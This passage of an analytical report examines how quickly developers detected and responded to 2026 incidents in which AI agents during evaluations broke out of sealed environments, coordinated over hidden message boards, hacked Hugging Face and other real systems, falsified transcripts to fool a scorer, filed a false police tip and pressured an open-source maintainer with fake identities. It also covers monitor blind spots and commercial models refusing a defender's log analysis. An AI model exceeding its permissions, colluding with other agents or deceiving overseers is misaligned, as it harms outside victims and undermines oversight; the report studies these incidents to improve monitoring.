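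The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column counts from July 11, when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Decision | Days from July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no halt | 46 before |
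| June 27 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network | On-call staff judge that the evaluation need not stop | 14 before |
| July 5 | Monitoring raises an alert after agents overload an internal service | Staff take the service offline, revoke credentials and begin a rebuild | 6 before |
| July 7 | The fixes are in place | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations | 4 before |
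| July 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | None at OpenAI, which does not know | 0 to 2 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by unknown attackers | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer | 5 after |
| July 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 8 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence of a link to the intrusion | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation | 9 after |

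The June alert came 14 days before the compromise, but the July 19 alert came eight days after the compromise began and six days after it ended. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasizes that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

The July 19 alert did not point to Hugging Face. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so while responding to its own intrusion, and the exchange led OpenAI to realize that the two incidents were the same.

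### The decisions in June and July

The June alert was easy to dismiss because ExploitGym tests models on attacking software, so activity that would look alarming elsewhere can look normal there. But the responders also correctly identified that agents were using an internal service as a message board and to move through the network. No task called for this, yet the responders still judged it acceptable.

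Stopping the evaluation would probably have caused little disruption, since OpenAI's halt to its cybersecurity evaluations in July lasted about two days. However, that halt didn't prevent the intrusion, so a similar one in June might not have either.

On July 5, staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They also reported the flaw to the service's developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But the agents regained internet access on July 8, a day after the restart, and set up a new message board by a different method.

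A short response delay can therefore be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the action was sufficient. OpenAI had closed the routes that agents had used, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same tendency to look for a way around them. The most important decision may have been the restart on July 7, which no alert accompanied.

The people who made the July decisions also lacked information that others in the company had. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it on June 27, but OpenAI reports that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. The outage could look to them like a security flaw to patch instead of the third sign in six weeks that agents were working together against their restrictions.

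OpenAI concedes in its technical report only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but in its summary of the same day it says they should have. Other developers had missed similar behavior, since Anthropic and Meta both reported in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

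### One signal or several

One alert came 14 days before the compromise, and another came eight days after it. The alerts concerned different events, so their dates only resemble a timing reversal, which requires the same signal and the same kind of behavior.

Staff made the May observations, which concerned agents in training. A security tool raised the June alert about activity on OpenAI's own network. The July 5 alert followed an outage. A security tool also raised the July 19 alert, which concerned a new attack on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI states that this attack was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. None of OpenAI's alerts detected the attack on Hugging Face, so the eight days don't measure how long its monitoring takes to detect an attack on another company. OpenAI might have needed even longer if the agents had not attacked its own systems on July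 19.

The 14-day lead is just as accidental. If OpenAI had waited until August 7 to restart its evaluations and the agents had then behaved the same way, the same June alert from the same tool would have come 45 days before the compromise.

The June activity was nonetheless an earlier, smaller instance of the same behavior as the July intrusion. Agents broke into an internal service before they broke into another company's. The June activity may also have made the intrusion more likely, because the model that drove the intrusion had been in training while the first message board and the unauthorized internet access were available. Rebuilding the service did not undo anything the model had learned from them.

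A fairer comparison uses behavior that OpenAI's monitoring could observe. Agents gained administrator control of the same internal service on June 26 and again on July 13, after the rebuild. The table also includes the first message board, which staff noticed without an alarm.

| Behavior | Onset (UTC) | First signal | Detection delay | First action that limited it | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
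| Agents use a message board | May 12 | Around May 26 | About 14 days | July 5 | About 40 days |
| Agents take control of the service | June 26, 20:15 | June 27 | 4 to 28 hours | July 5 | About 8 days |
| Agents take control of it again | July 13, 08:46 | July 19, 12:03 | 6 days | July 19, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |

D was positive in both takeovers and larger in July, when the consequences were more serious, so the delay grew rather than reversing. This is only one pair of events, and the June takeover was not routine. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same detection rule produced both alerts, so the change may reflect which activity each rule covered.

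The table also shows that detection took about a day at most in June, and the company then waited eight days to act. In July, detection took six days, but staff began to shut down the evaluation the same afternoon they detected the problem. A better detector would have helped in July, but in June it would only have delivered the same alert a few hours earlier to people who did not consider it a reason to stop.

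### Probing that rose during training

The model's training records contained an earlier warning. After the intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and evaluation runs, including the reasoning models write before they act. It found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the intrusion. This probing included searching for hidden files or grading code and testing the limits of the tools provided.

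Training sometimes rewarded agents for working around their limits. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, gave itself extra privileges and changed the time. It received a positive reward, which made similar behavior more likely on later tasks.

The gradual increase in the behavior fits the argument for early warning better than the alerts do. It left time between the first signs and the intrusion, and each instance was minor compared with what followed. Someone could have turned this precursor into a signal, but nobody at OpenAI was tracking the trend closely enough to act on it, and the measurements date from after the intrusion.

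OpenAI also looked for agents communicating without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during the training run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that counted every unauthorized message equally would have shown almost no change, because trivial messages far outnumbered serious ones.

Even with a chart of the right measure, developers would have faced a difficult decision. Probing may increase in many training runs that never lead to an attack, and developers sometimes want an agent to look for shortcuts. OpenAI notes that this makes the boundary hard to draw during training.

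### Whether a reasoning monitor would have helped

Before the intrusion, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning during many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not during the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

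The claim is plausible because the agents often stated the problem explicitly. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task or probably unauthorized, and then continued. Others read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. There was also a lot to detect. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its first message.

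"More than a day" still leaves the monitor's speed uncertain. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8, a little over three days before the first data left Hugging Face. A page at any time in the first two days would fit the claim. The monitor would then lead the breach but lag the agents' first forbidden step by anywhere from a few minutes to two days.

A day would also be a shorter lead than OpenAI had. The June alert came 14 days before the compromise and the July 5 alert six days before, and neither prevented it. The monitor could add a clearer account of the agents' intentions. A network alert shows that something is scanning machines, whereas an agent's reasoning may show that it is attacking another company and suspects it shouldn't.

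There are two reasons to expect less from the monitor in a future incident than in this one. OpenAI improved detection of these particular behaviors after it knew what had happened, so its test has the same weakness as Anthropic's tests of its new live monitors. OpenAI also does not report how many false pages the monitor would have sent over the same period. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or the claims in OpenAI's report, so it can't settle either point.

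A reasoning monitor also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Agents that wanted to deceive human overseers would be a harder problem.

OpenAI also reran a system that reviews an agent's risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Such a system can prevent an action without waiting for someone to respond to an alert, but OpenAI used it only in its products, not in these evaluations.

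### A new default after an alert

OpenAI changed both its monitors and its rules for responders. When responders receive a severe alert, they now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the responders instead asked whether the evidence required them to stop, and decided it did not.

The new rule might have limited the damage on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. Two hours and 40 minutes later, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its own security monitoring tool. Responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the theft.

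The responders may not have known at 12:33 what to pause. They connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, and OpenAI is still developing tools that can quickly halt all evaluations of a given type. A deadline for pausing is of limited use if responders need hours to find the source, because to meet it they would have to pause far more than the activity that caused the alert.

The rule's effect on the June decision is less certain. The alert was not a false positive, so the rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had rated it severe. But OpenAI might not have given that rating to a scan of the internal network during a hacking test. It is therefore writing criteria for escalating certain behaviors, including unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around restrictions. It also plans to specify who can stop a run and who must approve its restart, which addresses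 the mistake of July 7 more directly than a faster alarm would.

Full containment took longer than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on July 25, six days after the alert, it stopped all training and use of the main model. How long the response took depends on which of these actions counts as limiting the harm.

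### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

OpenAI could have acted on the June alert, but the agents later attacked a different company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had none of OpenAI's early signals, so it could only detect the intrusion once it had begun.

Hugging Face's security systems produce many signals of unusual activity, most of them harmless, and a language model sorts through them. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the correlation between several of these signals revealed the compromise, not any single one. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one.

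Each failed attempt adds a little evidence of an attack, so an alarm that accumulates evidence should go off sooner when there are many failures. But those failures also make it harder to find the attempt that worked and to decide which systems to repair. Hugging Face eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions, a task it considered impractical to do by hand.

Public accounts do not establish how long Hugging Face took to detect the intrusion. Its disclosure, published on Thursday, July 16, places the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13, or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on July 13, when the compromise stops in OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday, July 11. The detection delay could have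 been less than a day or more than two days. Either way, Hugging Face detected the intrusion well before OpenAI did, and may have taken as long to respond as to detect it.

Part of the delay may have occurred because the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This shortens the time before a person sees what the detector has found, without changing the detector itself.

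Other companies' safeguards hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Their safety systems could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Refusing such requests makes sense on ordinary traffic, but during the crisis the refusals were false alarms that delayed the defenders. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

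### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers found that it violated the usage policy. They also considered whether to tell the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company did not refer the account because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning."

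OpenAI deliberately chose not to refer the shooter's ChatGPT account to police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical piece by a law firm, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

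OpenAI learned of the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the police named the attacker. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed it. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the account to the police when it found it.

The first signal came 225 to 254 days before the attack, depending on the day in June, and the second came after it. How long it took to detect the first account is unknown because O'Leary does not date the messages that led to the flag. OpenAI banned the account the same month, but a ban limits only what a person can do with ChatGPT. The kind of action that might have limited the violence, such as a referral, came only after the attack.

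Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the early signal concerned a person's future attack rather than a model's behavior. The classifier flagged the user's messages after they were sent, as usual, and would have flagged them at the same time if no attack had followed. Its long lead over the attack therefore doesn't show that a lagging signal began to lead AI behavior.

### Acting on a distant threat

OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Reviewers who must find imminent risk tend to reject the earliest warnings. If someone plans an attack for tomorrow, their messages may contain a target, a weapon and a time. Eight months earlier, the same person may not have chosen any of these, so their messages would contain no plan for reviewers to find.

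The rule has a serious justification, because far more people write about violence than commit it, and a referral exposes private conversations to the police. The police can also do more with a specific plan than with a worrying conversation. Nobody can say whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting, since that depends on what the police could have found out and what the law would have let them do.

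The ban may have made any later warning harder to detect, because the banned account could no longer show whether the user's intentions had become more definite after June. The user had another account, but OpenAI's systems did not connect it with the first. O'Leary doesn't describe what the user wrote there, so it may have contained a clearer warning or none at all. Leaving a dangerous user on the service to watch her would also have been risky. A company that bans someone for possible violence therefore depends heavily on recognizing that person if they return.

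OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would report the June account if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

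Work on the new criteria began "several months" before the February 26 letter, so probably before the attack. O'Leary mentions no effort to apply them to accounts that reviewers had already banned. If OpenAI had reopened its closed cases when the criteria changed, it might have referred this account without any new signal. How useful that would have been depends on when the criteria changed and how many other old cases would have met the new standard.

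The 30-minute rule for AI agents would suit such cases poorly. If OpenAI pauses an evaluation by mistake, it loses some research time and can restart it, but it can't take back a report to the police, and the person reported may face a search, an arrest or a frightening visit. Reviewers therefore need stronger evidence before making a report. When a threat is months away, they also have time to collect more evidence, consult experts and reconsider the case, if somebody keeps it open.

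## Audits, retrospective reviews and outside warnings

In July 2026, Anthropic searched stored records and found that its models had broken into real systems without triggering an alarm to the company. It began the search because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Such searches can uncover behavior that users and automated monitors missed, but audits and retrospective reviews are normally the slowest oversight signals.

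### Why audits are slow

Audit dates usually don't depend on the behavior the audits might uncover. Anthropic publishes a system card of test results with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). If a company starts an audit of its records every 13 weeks and each audit takes six weeks, behavior that begins at a random time precedes the next audit by 6.5 weeks on average. The average lag is then 12.5 weeks, and the longest is 19.

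Auditors also rarely read everything. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 50% chance would have required sampling about 11%. The reviewer would then have had to recognize the problem. If the sample missed all six, the next audit might have missed them too, since it would probably have covered newer records.

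For a review of stored records D is always positive, but a shock can change when the review starts and how much it covers.

### The search of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. On July 23, Anthropic began searching for security evaluations in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

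Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

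Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and then broke into one company's application.

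The earliest incident dates from April, so Anthropic found it 85 to 114 days later, depending on the exact day. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

PyPI's security systems provided one quick outside signal when they removed the package after about an hour, which limited how many systems installed it. But the removal didn't alert anyone who could stop the model, and Anthropic told PyPI where the package had come from only after the July search. In the chain of dates set out at the start, the removal counts as a first observation without an alert.

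Without OpenAI's disclosure, the detection delay might have been much longer. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on September 2 that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It is hard to prove that they never would have, since a later audit might have found the incidents, but the sampling figures make an early discovery unlikely. Casar (2026) also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before July 23. If someone had, part of the apparent detection delay was a response delay.

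OpenAI's disclosure came after all three break-ins but three days before Anthropic discovered them. It also came before any further break-ins that might have occurred if Anthropic had not stopped some evaluations on July 23, but nobody can know whether there would have been any.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. The agents missed a set of evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Preparing for an outside audit therefore exposed the incident before the audit began, but six to eight months after it happened.

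Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding known cases is a useful check, but all four came from one partner's evaluations and involved the same kind of fault, so they don't show how well the search would find other kinds.

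Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the incidents. On July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had written that its surroundings were simulated. By September 9, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward this belief despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

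The reruns also weakened a finding from July that Anthropic had cited as a reason for cautious optimism. The internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but in most of the reruns it continued.

Anthropic found the three incidents in one day but took almost seven more weeks to publish a better explanation of them. Early disclosure was still right for the affected organizations because they needed to replace leaked credentials. Anyone judging the models' safety would have done better to wait for the September explanation.

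### The October findings

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says the known ones had minimal impact.

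In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

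The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. This prevented the harm but did not alert anyone that an AI model had sent the tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after Claude had sent it.

The police called the delay unacceptable, but it is less clear which delay they meant. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the complaint is that Anthropic took two months to report the incident, while Bot Mutiny describes it as two months to detect and report it. The remedy depends on when Anthropic found the tip. If it found the tip in late July, it detected the problem quickly but took more than two months to tell the police. If it found the tip in late September, monitoring was slow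 but the company notified the police promptly.

In *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, Cross (2026) reports that another model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, some in May and some in August, after a practice form failed to load. Cross also reports that Anthropic found them through an internal audit that began in July. If those dates are right, the August applications went out while the audit was under way. Auditing old records doesn't stop new behavior, and Anthropic did not announce until October that it had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

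Anthropic may also have been watching other models more closely. It says that in August it extended its offline monitoring to most remaining internal uses of its frontier models as agents. Cross describes the model that submitted the visa forms as non-frontier, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models. A weaker model can fill in a police form just as easily as a more capable one, though it is reasonable to watch the most capable models first.

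Incidents counted by disclosure date increased suddenly between July and October 2026. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed six more incidents in September, along with a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment. But Anthropic's cases began between January and August. At least part of the increase arose because companies were searching harder, so it is poor evidence that models suddenly began to behave worse.

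### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident much sooner. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them over 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

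On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

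The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, so the detection delay was about three days and the response delay about an hour. AISI eventually counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

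The timing was partly chance. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, and its general security tools reacted to Tor, which the agent used to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that attacked the same project over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The maintainer may have seen that the code was malicious before AISI did, but could hardly have known that a government test was behind the false identities.

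The table compares this incident with Anthropic's.

| Behavior in 2026 | Onset | Discovery | Detection delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Collecting records for METR |
| Earliest incident found in the July search | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the police | July 18 | By October 7 | At most 81 days | An internal audit |
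| Agents in AISI's test act against outsiders | July 25 | July 28 | About 3 days | An alert about network traffic |

Anthropic found its break-ins through a search that began in July, so an incident from April was bound to have a longer delay than one from June. These delays therefore don't measure how fast its reviewers worked. AISI's delay is a better measure of its monitoring, because the behavior itself triggered the alert.

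AISI also received an outside warning from OpenAI's disclosure, which came four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave and so led the behavior in this case. The warning was imperfect, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment and AISI had left its own open on purpose. But it showed that agents with a hard security task might attack outsiders. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

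Anthropic had a second warning that it had not yet published. By July 24, it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a similar exercise. AISI's agents began the next day, and AISI stopped the runs on July 28. Anthropic published its findings on July 30. A private message to everyone testing Mythos 5 could have reached AISI about a day before its agents began, though AISI would still have had to decide to pause.

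Like Anthropic, AISI then reviewed its old records. It scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI published its fuller investigation of why the model acted this way on October 23, almost three months after the alert (AISI, 2026).

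### Audits that can come first

An audit that tests what a system could do can give warning before the system does it. A very simple audit might have prevented the four break-ins in Irregular's environments. Before each evaluation, someone could have tried to open a public webpage from the test machine. This check takes minutes and produces almost no false alarms, because an open connection in a supposedly sealed environment is a fault whether or not a model uses it.

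Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the task has a solution. Impossible tasks had also pushed OpenAI's agents toward cheating. AISI found that some of its own prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although the agent also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

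Audits of the models themselves have a weaker record. Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed milder forms of the behavior. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. But Anthropic says its audits did not reveal problems this severe. It had never tested models on a security exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

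The company has since built that test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Running the test before release could give early warning about future models. Its results are hard to interpret, however, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

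Auditors can look further back, at how a company trains its models. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after noticing reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without completing the task. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that models could cheat on. To study the effects of such faults, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments with known opportunities for cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems.

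These checks examined a possible cause of the break-ins, so they could in principle have given warning before anyone had a transcript to review. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic only suspects that imperfect environments contributed to the break-ins, and it has not identified a single cause.

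Outside auditors can also examine whether a company would notice a problem. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how reliably the tests would reveal a misaligned model. Nobody knew yet that an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. METR raised its doubt months before Anthropic discovered the incident, and the doubt later proved reasonable, but it did not indicate where to look.

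In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and after seeing examples withheld from the public, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Although this judgment came three months after the period it covered, it matters most as a warning about what Anthropic might miss in future.

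Journalists and campaigners run tests too, usually on products already on sale. In August 2025, xAI released an image and video tool for Grok with a "spicy" setting, and it generated topless footage of Taylor Swift for a reporter at The Verge who had not asked for nudity. The same month, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked US regulators to investigate the tool. From late December, X users had Grok edit large numbers of photographs to undress women and, in some cases, children. On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation on its platform to paying users, and it announced further restrictions the following week.

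The August warnings came about four months before the scandal and five months before the first of these restrictions, but after the behavior itself had begun. In May 2025 users were already asking Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs, and it sometimes complied. The usual timing did not reverse, since reporters test new products soon after release whether or not a scandal follows.

### What reporting deadlines limit

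Several rules now limit how long a developer may wait before reporting a serious incident. Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific limits, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

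The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that these periods start when the company learns of the incident. They therefore limit the time between discovery and disclosure, but not the detection delay. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after identifying them, well within 15 days, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The immediate disclosure that a White House task force demanded in October, according to Cross, would not limit the detection delay either.

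A reporting deadline at one company can speed up detection at another. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20 and disclosed it the next day, and Anthropic found its own incidents three days later. If OpenAI had waited two weeks to disclose, Anthropic would probably have started its search later too. This benefit depends on the news reaching other developers, so a confidential report to a regulator would not have prompted Anthropic's search unless the regulator had passed on the warning.

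Deadlines also give companies a reason not to search their records, since a company that never searches has nothing to report. The Next Web emphasizes how expensive it was for Anthropic to find out what its models had done, and few other developers could search on that scale. Outsiders can find some of what companies don't report. After OpenAI's disclosures, researchers said that its agents had used at least ten websites the company had not mentioned.

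A law could limit detection delay by requiring developers to search their evaluation records at fixed intervals. A monthly search as good as the one in July would have found the April incident by the end of May, but it would have missed the January incident, as Anthropic's first search did.

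## Whether the early signals are more than hindsight

Most of the early signals in these cases became public only because a disaster followed. OpenAI disclosed its ban of the Tumbler Ridge account after the shooting, and it described the June alert about its agents after they had broken into Hugging Face. Companies rarely publish similar alerts that led to nothing. The apparent leads may therefore be a product of hindsight. Investigators search the records after a disaster and find warnings, but they might have found much the same warnings in an uneventful month.

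### Warnings before chance failures

Boettiger and Hastings compare this mistake with the one in *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case. A mathematics instructor had testified that fewer than 1 person in 12 million would match the victim's description, and the defendant matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Even if an innocent person is very unlikely to match, a person who matches may still be innocent, because a large population can contain several matches. Statisticians call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy.

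Likewise, five disasters that each followed an alert show how often an alert precedes a disaster, but not how many alerts had no disaster after them.

In one of Boettiger and Hastings's simulations of chance shifts, an animal population collapsed in 266 of 1,000 runs, and many of the 266 showed stronger warning signs beforehand than the runs as a whole. Boettiger and Hastings don't count these warnings as correct, even though the populations collapsed, because each population was still more likely to recover at the time of the warning. An alarm based on the same signs would often have gone off before a recovery.

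### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 chatbot user in 10 million will commit an attack, and that a classifier flags 99% of these people and 0.1% of everyone else. A billion users would include 100 future attackers. The classifier would flag 99 of them and about a million other people, or about 10,000 false flags for each true one.

Bayes' rule gives the same result:

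odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of attackers flagged / share of others flagged).

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by 990, but those odds start at 1 in 10 million, so there are still about 10,000 false flags for each true one. Catching every attacker would barely change that ratio, and making a tenth as many mistakes would still leave about 1,000 false flags for each true one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) adds that the problem gets worse as the monitored population grows, if the number of real targets stays the same.

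Overseers can improve these odds in several ways, each with a cost. The figures below are also illustrative.

| What the overseer requires | Attackers caught | False flags per true one |
|---|---|---|
| One flag, among all users | 99% | 10,100 |
| One flag, in a group where 1 in 10,000 will attack | 99% of those in the group | 10 |
| The same, if the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the group | 99% of those in the group | 505 |
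| Two independent flags, among all users | 98% | 10 |
| Two flags, if half the people wrongly flagged once are flagged again | 98% | 5,100 |
| One flag and a report from a relative | 30% | 0.3 |

Looking only at a narrower group, such as users who have described a specific target, helps because each member is more likely to be an attacker. But the group's harmless members also resemble attackers more than the average user does, so the classifier will probably make more mistakes about them. OpenAI notes that people discuss violence when talking about the news, history, politics and fiction. This approach also misses attackers outside the group.

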